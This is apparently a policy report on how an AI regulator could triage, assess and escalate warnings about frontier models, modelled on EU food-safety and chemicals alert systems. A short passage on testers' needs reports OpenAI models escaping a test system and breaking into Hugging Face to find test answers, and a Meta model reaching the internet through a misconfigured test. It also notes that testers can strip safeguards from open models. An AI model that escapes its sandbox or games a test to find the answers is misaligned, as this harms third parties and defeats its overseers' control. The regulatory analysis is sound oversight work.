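| Severity of one successful use or failure | Minor injury, or a loss up to €100,000 | One death or a few serious injuries, or up to €10 million | 2 to 50 deaths, or up to €1 billion | More than 50 deaths, or over €1 billion |
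| Reach | The developer's own staff | Customers the developer has vetted | Any customer, but the developer can cut off access | Anyone, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Susceptibility | Nearly all likely targets have working defences | Most do | Few do | No defence exists |
| Imminence | Harm is possible in over two years | In six months to two years | Within six months | Now |
| Evidence | One report that nobody has checked | One credible test, or several independent reports | A second team has repeated the test | Documented use in the real world |

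The first four scores determine priority. The evidence score stays separate, because including it would lower the priority of grave but poorly documented dangers and reward developers for withholding data. It determines the next step for a high-priority signal, which needs a test if the evidence is weak and a decision if it is strong.

The following three signals are hypothetical. In the first, a company publishes the weights of a model that scores the same on a cyber test as a restricted model did nine months earlier. Two teams have confirmed the result. In those nine months, most large organisations repaired the flaws that the restricted model could exploit, but many small ones did not.

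The second signal comes from a developer's own test of a model that only its staff can use. The model gave a novice workable instructions for producing a dangerous virus that has no vaccine. The developer plans to release the model publicly in four months.

The third concerns a companion app for teenagers, due in two months, whose model tends to agree with users' delusions. Several people who tried an early version have reported this independently.

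| Signal | Severity | Reach | Susceptibility | Imminence | Sum | Product | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 96 | 3 |
| Virus instructions | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 48 | 2 |
| Companion app | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 54 | 2 |

The open model ranks first whether the scores are added or multiplied. The virus instructions rank second when the scores are added, because high scores for severity and susceptibility make up for low reach, but last when the scores are multiplied, because a single score of 1 keeps the product low.

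A good argument for multiplying the scores is that a hazard that reaches nobody does no harm. But multiplying treats the scores as real quantities, and a reach of 4 may mean a million times as many people as a reach of 1, not four times as many. If each step on a scale stands for the same multiple, adding is correct, just as one can multiply 100 by 1,000 by adding the zeros (2 + 3 = 5) to get 100,000. The severity scale works roughly like this, since each limit in euros is 100 times the one before, but the susceptibility scale does not.

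The regulator should therefore calculate both totals and look closely at any signal whose rank differs between them. Here the difference comes from the score for reach, which counts today's users. If staff score the model as it will be after release, reach rises from 1 to 3, the sum becomes 14 and the product 144, and the virus instructions move to the top of both lists. Staff should score reach as of the next planned release. Any signal with a severity of 4 should also go straight to assessment whatever its total, as cancer evidence does at the FDA.

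The open-model signal was also predictable. When the restricted model reached its score, the regulator could have opened a file with an instruction to act as soon as any open model matched that score. AISI's latest estimate of the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, so nine months was a long warning. With the file ready, staff would have only a few things to check on the day of release, such as whether the score holds up on private tests and which targets are still exposed. They should not assume that equal scores mean equal danger, because users of an open model can remove its safeguards.

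### Why most flagged signals are false alarms

Even careful sorting produces mostly false alarms when real risks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 signals arrive and 10 of them are real. Triage catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- real risks flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50

Only about 15% of the flagged signals are real risks, although triage judged roughly 95% of all the signals correctly. That share depends heavily on how common real risks are. It would be 67% if 100 of the 1,000 signals were real risks, and less than 2% if only one were.

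A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it also catches 90% of the real risks and passes 10% of the false alarms, about 8 real risks and 5 false alarms remain, so 62% of these signals are real. The check takes relatively little work, because staff apply it to 59 signals rather than 1,000. But the system now misses about two of the ten real risks instead of one.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If a second panel reads the same briefing note as the first, it will probably believe many of the same false alarms. The second check should use different evidence, such as a new test of the model.

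### When to escalate

How sure the regulator needs to be depends on what is at stake. It should escalate a signal, to whoever has the power and duty to act, when

*p* × *L* × *a* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the risk is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *a* the share of that loss that acting would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by *L* × *a* gives the lowest probability that justifies escalation. For a loss of €1 billion, of which action would avoid 10%, at a cost of €2 million:

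*p* > 2 million / (1 billion × 0.1) = 0.02, or 2%

In the example of 1,000 signals, a new signal has a 1% chance of being real, which is below the threshold for acting. After the first check the chance is 15%, well above the threshold. If the loss were €50 million, the threshold would be 40%, so the regulator would need the second check, which raises the chance to 62%.

The next table gives the average net gain for each signal that passes the first check. The figures are calculated as if the second check used no resources, which favours waiting.

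| Loss if the risk is real | Act after the first check | Wait for an instant second check | Wait for a second check that halves the avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €13.4 million | €13.4 million | €6.5 million |
| €50 million | –€1.2 million | €0.2 million | –€0.1 million |

For the larger loss, the second check gains nothing even when it is free and instant, because the money it saves on false alarms is no more than the loss from the real risks it wrongly rejects. If it causes delay, waiting for it is much worse than acting on the first check alone. For the smaller loss, the second check is worthwhile only if it is quick. A regulator that puts every signal through the same number of checks will therefore act too slowly on the most dangerous ones or too hastily on the rest.

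The cost of acting should include the harm from false alarms, such as people losing access to a useful model for a month. Frequent false alarms also reduce *a*, because hospitals and companies that have responded to several may ignore the next warning.

### When the probability is a guess

The formula is less precise than it looks. EFSA's experts found probabilities too difficult to estimate, and AI experts have fewer past cases to go on. If a panel thinks the chance is somewhere between 0.5% and 8%, it cannot tell whether the chance exceeds a threshold of 2%. The loss is uncertain too. The 2% threshold assumes a loss of €1 billion, but it would be 20% for a loss of €100 million and 0.2% for a loss of €10 billion.

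It is easier if staff calculate the threshold first, then ask each panel member whether the probability is clearly above it, clearly below it or too close to call. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 15% may still be quite sure that the probability is above 2%. If the panel can't tell, the regulator should pay for the test most likely to settle the question, and escalate anyway if the results would come too late to prevent the harm.

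If the loss is €1 trillion and the other figures are unchanged, the threshold falls to 0.002%, or one in 50,000. No panel can distinguish that probability from one in five million, so the formula would justify escalating almost any frightening story. A minimum standard of evidence prevents this. An unchecked report should lead to a cheap and immediate test, and more expensive action should require at least level 2 on the evidence scale.

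People can also adjust the figures to get the answer they want. An official who wants to avoid a dispute with a developer can do so by lowering the estimated probability from 3% to 1%. One group should therefore estimate the probability before another estimates the cost of acting, and the regulator should keep both estimates on file.

### Who should sit on the panel

To have its scoring tool reviewed, the FDA hired a contractor, which approached 15 experts. Five were available and together had the right skills, and the contractor screened them for real or apparent conflicts of interest. All five worked at universities or government agencies. An AI regulator could find it hard to fill a panel this way, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, own shares in those companies or depend on them for access.

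Conflicts of interest can also lead people to overrate a risk. A company that sells access to a restricted model benefits if the regulator acts against a free competitor, so neither its staff nor the staff of the company that published the open model should vote on the open-model signal.

| Member | What they contribute | Possible conflict | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | Knowledge of how the models work | Their employer may lose or gain from the verdict | Answer questions, then leave before the discussion and vote |
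| Outside evaluators | Skill in reading test results | They need contracts and access from developers | No vote on a client of the past two years |
| Academic and nonprofit researchers | Specialist knowledge, for example of viruses | Their funders may favour or fear AI | Declare funding and shares; no vote if they own shares in an affected company |
| People who protect likely targets, such as hospital security staff | Knowledge of which defences work | They may want money for defences | Vote |
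| The regulator's own staff | Memory of earlier cases | They may defend past verdicts | Chair the panel, without a vote |

A majority vote is too strict for dangers that become worth acting on at a probability of 2%. A better rule would send a signal forward if at least a third of the voting members support it. Of the eight topics in EFSA's June 2026 survey, only the nodavirus (7 of 17) and *Cryptosporidium* (6 of 16) would have passed under that rule.

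## Turning a signal into an assessed risk

After a signal passes triage, someone has to find out whether the risk is real. Most food signals stall at this stage for lack of data. This happened to 17 of the 25 signals that EFSA's networks characterised in 2025.

### Following up undecided signals

Hydrocyanic acid, a poison that some nuts and oilseeds release, is a typical case. In June 2026 EFSA's national experts noted that people may be taking in more of it as they eat more of these foods, often raw. They knew of no rise in acute poisonings and had little data on long-term exposure. They recommended monitoring consumption, refining the exposure estimates and collecting better data. The minutes list no institution, budget or date for this work, so the experts could easily be discussing the topic again in 2027 with the same gaps.

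At that meeting, the network reviewed new evidence on eight older topics, including recent studies on whether 6PPD-quinone, the tyre chemical that killed the Seattle salmon, gets into food. It left all eight files closed. That may have been right, but the minutes contain no standard for what evidence would have been enough to reopen one.

An AI regulator should let a panel record "further information needed" only if the panel also writes down a question, an owner, a budget and a date. The table lists all four for the nuts and for the hypothetical companion app from the previous section. The figures are illustrative.

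| | Hydrocyanic acid in nuts and seeds | Companion app for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of people who eat these foods daily exceed the safe intake? | In conversations scripted by psychiatrists, does the app endorse delusions more often than general-purpose chatbots do? |
| Owner | A named scientist at one national food institute | A named tester at the safety institute |
| Budget | €80,000 for laboratory tests and a consumption survey | €30,000 for psychiatrists' time and computing |
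| Date | Eight months | 30 days, a month before launch |
| Result that settles it | Above 1%: emerging risk. Below 0.1%: close. | More than twice as often: escalate. No more often: close. |

Writing the question takes the most care. A goal such as "improve monitoring" has no definite answer, so nobody can tell when the work is finished. Before paying for a study, each panel member should write down which result would change their vote. If no result would change anyone's vote, the study is not worth commissioning.

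The escalation formula gives a rough upper limit on what to spend on a second check. In the earlier example with a possible loss of €50 million, a free and instant check gained €0.2 million on average, while acting without it lost money. Without the check, the regulator's better option was to ignore the signal, for a gain of zero, so the check is worth at most €0.2 million. A €1 million study of that signal would cost more than it could save on average.

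If the date arrives without an answer, the owner can extend it once. After that, the panel has to escalate the signal or close it on the evidence it has.

### What the EU lets its chemicals agency demand

The European Union's 2025 chemicals data law addresses missing data directly, with two new tools for ECHA, the chemicals agency.

Article 23 creates an observatory for substances that need extra scrutiny. The Commission chooses them, mainly because they are new or because regulators are unusually unsure about them. ECHA gathers and publishes reliable information on their properties, safety, uses and presence on the market, and commissions studies to fill important gaps. The observatory expands on one for nanomaterials that ECHA set up in 2017. The Commission is supposed to use signals from the new early warning system when it chooses substances, but the law set the deadline for the first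 list at 2 July 2026, six months before the deadline for the warning system.

Article 24 lets ECHA commission scientific studies, including studies of emerging risks named in the early warning system's yearly report. The Commission can also require a study. Where there is "serious controversy or conflicting results", it can ask ECHA to arrange a check of evidence used in an ECHA assessment.

When a study needs a sample, ECHA sends a draft request to a company that makes, imports, mixes or sells the substance. The request gives the quantity, the form and the delivery date. The company has 30 days to comment. ECHA then confirms or amends the request, and the company must supply the sample free of charge. ECHA publishes the study's results, though the company can ask it to keep some details of the sample confidential.

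These powers have several limits:

- ECHA can commission a study only if existing chemicals law cannot produce the results, and only after consulting the member states. Tests on vertebrate animals are a last resort.
- It cannot commission studies whose main purpose is research.
- It can demand samples of substances and mixtures only.
- The law requires penalties for companies that fail to register their studies, but prescribes none for refusing a sample.
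- Neither article restricts the sale of anything, and companies still have to prove that they comply with chemicals law even when ECHA pays for a study.

These limits could have caused problems in the case of 6PPD-quinone. ECHA might have had to reject the Seattle search as research, since nobody knew which chemical to study. It could have demanded 6PPD from a manufacturer, but not a tyre, because EU law treats a tyre as an "article" and not as a substance or mixture. An AI law should therefore cover open-ended testing and give testers the product as people use it, including its tools.

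The 30-day comment period is also too long for AI. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model. An AI regulator could allow two working days for comments and require the developer to provide access in the meantime.

### What testers need

Assessors need access to the model, as they would need a sample of a chemical. This includes access to a version without safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, AISI found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested over two years. A test of the public version therefore partly measures how hard the testers worked to get past refusals. Testing both versions shows what the model can do and how much protection the safeguards add.

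*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes similar access for a US agency. The agency would get extensive "black-box" access (sending the model inputs and reading its outputs), some "white-box" access to the model's inner workings, and the developer's documents and test results. Ortega expects white-box access only to speed up the other tests, not to explain reliably why a model did something. But the agency would get this access only to investigate an incident after public release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

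Testers also need secure computers, as two accidents in the summer of 2026 showed. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes how OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in a test system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. In the other accident, a security firm's misconfigured test let a Meta model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in an outside service. A regulator that tests models without safeguards therefore has to stop them from reaching outside systems, as well as protect them from theft.

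Specialists have to be under contract before the signal arrives, because finding a virologist with a security clearance can take longer than the assessment.

Testers can easily forget to compare what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. Instructions for an attack add little danger if a novice could find them with a search engine. To measure the difference, testers can randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to use the model and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, then count how many in each half complete a harmless version of the task. Suppose 10% would succeed without the model and 30% with it. Testers would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with ten people in each group would probably miss it.

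### Who has access now

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In July 2026 the British government told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent frontier models before release. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. The same article says the administration reversed the request in October. The request left AISI's access in doubt for weeks.

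*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in the UK's AI rules. It also notes that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but that would give it little leverage over a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free.

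CAISI also relies on voluntary access, and its position has weakened. The US government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year (about an eighth of AISI's budget), has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently become involved in supervising its staff.

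In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Later that month six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them, but their results could still be useful to a regulator with the right to see them.

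The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before evaluating a model, and can do so only when a company's documents are not enough to check compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Act's exemption for research and testing may also prevent the Office from evaluating models that a company uses only internally.

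### Two published assessments

CAISI reported an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields. The AI Security Institute tested V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, only on hacking, and estimated a lag of four to seven months. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. But a hospital that had planned its defences around CAISI's overall figure would have overestimated its lead time by one to four months.

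The joint study of Kimi K3 was published within seven days of the model's release. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. Four successes in 40 attempts would have narrowed that range to between 4% and 23%. A week was therefore enough to establish that K3 could carry out the attack, but not to estimate precisely how often it would succeed.

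### A ten-day assessment

For the hypothetical open-model signal, testers can download the model without anyone's permission. To run the older, restricted model whose hacking score it matched for comparison, they need permission from its developer.

Ten working days is a tight limit, since METR needs one to two weeks just to measure a time horizon. The regulator can meet it if private tests are ready and computers and specialists are already reserved.

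On the first day, the team writes down the question it wants to answer. For this signal, it could be whether someone with ordinary computer skills can use the model to break into a small organisation that has not fixed known security flaws. Ortega suggests that developers list the claims a model's safety depends on and treat anything that weakens one as an incident. The team can list its own assumptions in the same way, for example that an attacker still needs expert help.

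| Days | Question | What would raise concern | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is the score genuine? | The model does as well on private tests as on public ones | It cheated, or succeeds only on published problems |
| 2–5 | What can it do with tools and without safeguards? | Testers remove its refusals within hours, and each success costs little | It needs expensive hardware or an expert at every step |
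| 3–7 | What does it add? | Novices get much further with it than with a search engine or older open models | An older open model does nearly as well |
| 3–8 | Who is exposed? | Scans find the unrepaired flaws in many clinics and local councils | Most of the remaining systems are offline or unimportant |
| 9 | What has the team missed? | Reviewers who see the raw results but not the draft find abilities that the team overlooked | They find an error that inflated the results |
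| 10 | How sure is the team? | The main finding survives even the most cautious reading of the results | It depends on one test or one disputed assumption |

If the score is not genuine, the team can stop on the second day and move to the next signal. The same timetable applies to a closed model, even if the developer stalls. If testers have no access by the third day, the team should assume that the model can do whatever the most capable comparable model can, and record who refused access. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad result by delaying access.

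The report on day ten should state separately how likely its conclusion is and how good the evidence is. EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty ties words to numbers ("likely" means 66% to 90%), and an AI regulator could use the same scale. For example, the team might write that a novice can likely break into a small unpatched network with the model's help. It would add that the model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, suggesting a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%, that the evidence is moderate because the test network had no defenders, and that the finding expires in three months or when a stronger open model appears.

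### What ten days cannot settle

The team could recruit perhaps a dozen novices in a week, far fewer than the 124 in the example above. With so few, the team can notice if the model turns beginners into competent attackers, but would probably miss a smaller effect that still matters when thousands of people have the model.

It also cannot show whether criminals will adopt the model. Victims often discover an attack weeks later, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. The results will also go out of date quickly as users improve the model.

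Biological risks are harder still to assess. In the hypothetical virus case, virologists can judge within days whether a model's instructions look right, but proving they work would mean making the virus. A regulator should not do that, so the assessors would have to rely on expert judgement and on trials with harmless organisms, which can take months.

### Acting on partial evidence or waiting

The regulator should wait for further testing only if the results could change its decision. Suppose that after ten days the panel puts the chance of serious attacks with the open model between 30% and 80%, with a possible loss of €1 billion. If a warning to small organisations has the same cost and effect as the action in the earlier €1 billion example, its threshold is 2%. The panel's whole range is far above that, so the regulator should send the warning at once.

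Emergency repairs are a closer call. If they cost €60 million and would avoid 12% of the loss, the threshold is

60 million / (1 billion × 0.12) = 0.5, or 50%

This falls inside the panel's range, so more evidence could settle whether to make the repairs. But attackers are already at work, so repairs will prevent less of the loss if the regulator waits. If the share of the loss that repairs can avoid halves every month, a half-month delay cuts it from 12% to about 8.5%, and the threshold rises to 71%. The regulator should wait only if it expects the new test to give a clear answer. In the meantime, it can start repairs at the most exposed clinics.

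Early action can cause harm that these figures leave out. The developer of a product named in a warning may lose customers even if the regulator later withdraws the warning. Readers may also mistake a partial assessment for a final one. The regulator should therefore publish the open questions with the warning and give a date by which it will answer them.

The choice is easier if the signal arrives before the developer publishes the weights. The regulator can then ask for a two-week delay and continue testing while the public has no copy. The developer loses some business and users wait two weeks longer for the model, but the delay does not give attackers a head start.

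## Passing warnings to those who can act

A good assessment protects people only if someone then restricts a product, repairs a weakness or warns those at risk. Many failures happen at this step. In two European food scandals, somebody had found the problem weeks or months before the authorities took effective action.

### Cereulide in infant formula

In late November 2025, Nestlé found traces of the toxin cereulide in infant formula at its factory in Nunspeet, the Netherlands, during routine checks on new equipment. Some strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* produce cereulide, and heat does not destroy it. It causes vomiting within hours. The illness is usually mild, but babies under six months can become dangerously dehydrated.

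The table combines the official timeline in the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) with a joint assessment by the EU's disease and food agencies (ECDC and EFSA), *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026). Some December dates come from Nestlé's own account in Best (2026), *Nestlé hits back at fresh cereulide claims*. The date of Italy's alert comes from a letter to the Commission by the campaign group foodwatch, *European response to massive baby milk contamination by cereulide toxin* (2026).

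| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The first contaminated oil leaves a Chinese supplier, and nobody notices |
| Late November 2025 | Nestlé finds cereulide in Nunspeet |
| 9–10 December | Nestlé informs the Dutch food authority (NVWA) and the Commission, and recalls 25 batches in 16 countries |
| 12 December | Italy posts an alert in RASFF, the EU's rapid alert system for food |
| 24 December | Nestlé traces the toxin to an oil blend that several of its factories use |
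| 29–30 December | A laboratory confirms that the oil is contaminated, and Nestlé tells the supplier and trade associations |
| 5 January 2026 | Nestlé extends the recall to more than 60 countries, and the NVWA issues its first public warning |
| 28 January | The Commission convenes national crisis coordinators |
| 2 February | EFSA publishes a safe dose for infants |
| 24 February | The Commission imposes controls on imports of the oil from China |

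Nestlé spent more than ten days on what it called a "health risk analysis" before informing the authorities, according to NL Times (2026). EU law requires a food company to inform them immediately if it believes a product is unsafe. Nestlé might argue that it did not yet believe this, since its early December results showed only traces, in products it still controlled. In March 2026 the NVWA was still examining whether companies had reported on time.

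The next 26 days of delay were largely due to a wrong guess about the cause. The contamination seemed to come from a single production line in Nunspeet, whose products Nestlé did not sell in the Netherlands, so the NVWA saw no need to warn Dutch parents. In fact it came from arachidonic acid oil, an ingredient that the Chinese supplier had sold to several manufacturers. A warning should therefore list every plausible cause, and its recipients should check who else would be exposed if each one were true.

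AI systems from different developers also share components and weaknesses. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a way to bypass one company's safeguards that also works on similar systems at other companies. Those companies need to hear about it before the first has finished its review.

The authorities also lacked an agreed limit. Until February the NVWA used 0.03 micrograms of cereulide per kilogram of body weight, which the Dutch health institute RIVM had recommended in 2013. EFSA's new figure of 0.014 lowered the limit for a 5-kilogram baby from 0.15 micrograms to 0.07. Danone then recalled products too. In September the Commission was still consulting on legal limits for formula, as Whitworth (2026) reported in *EU opens comments on cereulide limit proposals*.

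Contaminated oil circulated for about thirteen months before Nestlé found the toxin, and the wide recall followed roughly six weeks later. Late detection was a larger failure than slow escalation, but the six weeks were easier to shorten because Nestlé already knew about the toxin.

Whitworth (2026), in *Analysis of cereulide incident reveals persistent challenges in infant formula*, counts 144 suspected and confirmed patients in ten countries. The true number could be higher or lower, since few laboratories can test patients for cereulide and the symptoms resemble those of common viral infections. By mid-February, French investigators had found no link between recalled formula and the deaths of babies who had drunk it.

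According to the Commission's annual report, the response prevented further exposure "as soon as the contamination was found out". That is hard to reconcile with the report's own timeline, in which the recall did not reach most of the affected countries until January.

### Did the Dutch authorities alert the network?

According to foodwatch, the NVWA confirmed that Nestlé had informed it on 9 December, but the NVWA filed nothing in RASFF, so the first notification came from Italy three days later. Foodwatch's Ingrid Kragl called this "unacceptable" in DairyReporter's *Infant formula recall exposes broken EU safety monitoring and recall systems*. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, another campaign group, made the same charge in *Infant formula alert exposes gaps in EU food safety oversight* (2026).

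The Dutch government denies it. In written answers to parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), the health minister said that the NVWA filed one RASFF notification after Nestlé's first report in early December and another in early January. The Commission's report dates the first RASFF entry to 10 December, which supports the minister's timing, but it does not name the country that made the entry. Perhaps foodwatch could see only the public part of the system, where Italy's notification appeared first, though nobody has confirmed this.

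Even if foodwatch is right, the delay in alerting other countries lasted only days, and the wrong guess about the cause did more damage. Such disputes are still worth avoiding, and if the Commission published the time and sender of each alert once a case was over, anyone could check for delays.

Nestlé faces a similar dispute. Three public broadcasters reported in May 2026 that it had quietly withdrawn products in Austria and Germany from 24 December but had not officially informed France, Belgium and Switzerland until 5 January. Nestlé denies carrying out any "discreet" recall. The claim about France looks partly doubtful, because foodwatch's chronology lists a recall there on 11 December. However, foodwatch also cites an Austrian authority's press release about silent recalls. *Contaminated baby formula* (Dupin, 2026) reports that the matter has reached the French courts.

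### Fipronil in eggs

In November 2016 the NVWA received a tip that poultry farms were using fipronil, an insecticide illegal in poultry houses. The tip named the company responsible, Chickfriend. According to a motion in the Tweede Kamer's *Fipronil in eieren* (2017), it was already known that fipronil could get into eggs.

NVWA staff discussed the signals at a meeting on 12 December and later decided on a criminal investigation, but Chickfriend carried on. In early June 2017 Belgium's food agency told the NVWA that it had found fipronil in eggs, according to the inquiry's terms of reference, *Onderzoeksopzet ‘evaluatie crisis fipronil in eieren’* (2017). Belgium did not alert the rest of the EU through RASFF until 20 July. When the NVWA looked into Chickfriend that month, nobody mentioned the earlier tip, according to the trade news site Pluimveeweb's *Schippers bevestigt tip fipronil in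 2016*.

The farming organisation LTO put the damage at €100 million, and the affair led to the killing of nearly 3.6 million animals, according to Bakker. One member of parliament argued in the debate recorded by Tweede Kamer that the NVWA could have quietly tested some eggs after the tip. This seems right, because a few dozen tests would have cost so little that, by the cost threshold for escalation, they were worth doing even if the chance of contamination was well below 1%.

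A government-commissioned inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, found that the NVWA had responded inadequately to three signals in late 2016 and early 2017 and was unprepared for a food crisis. Sorgdrager told parliament that departments had passed the signals back and forth until they "landed nowhere", according to Pluimveeweb's *Sorgdrager*. The inquiry partly blamed politicians for weakening the NVWA through repeated budget cuts (Pluimveeweb's *Sorgdrager geeft iedereen een veeg uit de pan* gives the inquiry's main conclusions).

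More money might have helped, but the departments also treated the tip as evidence of an offence and did not determine whether people were eating the resulting food. A tip about a company selling illegal access to an AI model could be mishandled in the same way if investigators spend months building a case while customers use the model. The regulator should therefore send such a tip to criminal investigators and safety assessors at the same time.

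### Three escalation designs

European law has three different ways to make sure a warning reaches someone. RASFF is the fastest. Under rules from 2019, a national authority has 48 hours after learning of a serious risk to send an alert, and the Commission has 24 hours to check it and pass it on. Countries then send follow-ups with details such as where a batch went. *Cereulid in Säuglingsnahrung zeigt Bedeutung des Schnellwarnsystems* (2026), from the German food authority BVL, reports that RASFF carried over 5,300 original notifications and about 18,000 follow-ups in 2025. The cereulide case had produced more than 20 notifications and about 600 follow-ups by May 2026. Investigators used this shared information to identify the common supplier.

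But RASFF only delivers information. Each country decides whether to order a recall, so consumers in neighboring countries can be protected at different times.

The EU sets deadlines for acting on warnings about new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that no international treaty yet controls. When a new drug looks dangerous, the European Union Drugs Agency requests information from governments and other agencies, and has five weeks to write a first report. The Commission then has two weeks to ask for a full risk assessment, which the agency's experts must complete in six weeks. If the Commission decides against a ban, it must explain its reasons to the European Parliament and the Council within another six weeks. If it adopts a ban, countries have six months to put it into their own law.

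These deadlines cover only part of the time between a drug's appearance and its ban. The opioid isotonitazene was on sale in Europe by April 2019. EU experts assessed it in May 2020, the Commission adopted a ban that September, and countries had until June 2021 to apply it, more than two years after the drug appeared. By then sellers could offer chemically similar drugs that the ban did not cover. AI regulators face the same problem if they restrict one named model but not others with the same ability.

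The third design is Article 22 of the European Union's 2025 chemicals data law. Each year the European Environment Agency will compile signals of new chemical risks into a report, with the first due by 2 July 2027. Under what can be called an act-or-justify rule, authorities then have nine months to consider regulatory, policy or enforcement action, and must explain why if they decide to take none.

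| | RASFF | New psychoactive substances | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Any member of the network | EU Drugs Agency | European Environment Agency |
| Recipient | Commission, then all members | Commission and member states | EU and national authorities |
| Deadline | 48 hours to report, 24 hours to pass it on | 19 weeks in all for the report, request, assessment and any refusal | Nine months after each yearly report |
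| If the recipient does nothing | The network has informed everyone, but no measure follows | The Commission owes an explanation | The authorities owe a justification |

Article 22 improves on the food law's Article 34, which lets recipients ignore a warning without giving a reason. Still, an authority could satisfy Article 22 fairly easily. The report goes to many authorities and none of them is in charge, so each may expect another to act. The article does not specify who should receive a justification or how detailed it must be, and it sets no penalty for a late one. An authority that took one minor measure would arguably not owe an explanation.

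### What nine months means for AI

Nine months may be reasonable for a chemical that has been in use for decades. AI gets cheaper much faster than that allows. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After *m* months, the cost has therefore fallen by a factor of

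13^(m/12)

which is about 7 after nine months. The worst case under Article 22 is 21 months, because a signal that just misses one yearly report waits twelve months for the next, and the authorities then have their nine. By that time the cost has fallen about 90-fold. The table applies this to a dangerous task that costs €10,000 when the warning arrives.

| Timetable | Delay | Fall in cost | New cost of the task |
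|---|---|---|---|
| RASFF alert | 3 days | 2% | €9,800 |
| Psychoactive substances, to a refusal with reasons | 19 weeks | 2.5-fold | €3,900 |
| Article 22, signal arrives just in time for the report | 9 months | 7-fold | €1,500 |
| Psychoactive substances, to national bans | About 13 months | 16-fold | €620 |
| Article 22, signal just misses the report | 21 months | 90-fold | €110 |

The true factor for any particular task could be very different. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of answering a question on a hard science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents, which is more than 80-fold a year. A lower cost adds danger only if cost was holding people back. A criminal gang could have paid €10,000 from the start, but far more people can afford €110.

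A cost that falls 13-fold a year halves roughly every 14 weeks. A regulator that wants to decide before the cost of a dangerous task halves must fit all its work into that time, including running tests and debating what to do. An AI regulator can keep Article 22's duty to give reasons, but has to replace the yearly report with separate warnings and set the deadline in days.

### Who can act on AI warnings now

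Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model. Since August 2026, Article 93 has also let the Office require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

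Under Article 90, the AI Office "may" use its powers after an alert, but it has no deadline for replying and need not give reasons for a refusal. The chemicals law does impose a duty to respond, but it grants no new power to restrict anything. Requiring the Office under Article 90 to either act or explain why it won't would be a fairly small change to a system that already has most of the other parts it needs.

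| Body | What it can do with a warning | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Send a qualified alert | Cannot restrict a model |
| EU AI Office | Investigate, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model | Cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded |
| US CAISI | Test models by agreement and advise | Cannot require reports or enforce anything |
| California | Seek penalties of up to $1 million for each breach of SB 53 | Cannot withdraw a model under that law |
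| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement and advise ministers | Has no legal right to access or to restrict a model |
| UK sector regulators, such as the FCA | Act against companies they supervise | Most AI developers fall outside their sectors |

In the United States and Britain, therefore, a warning about a frontier model usually leads to a request to the company. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has a mandate to require incident reports or enforce a response.

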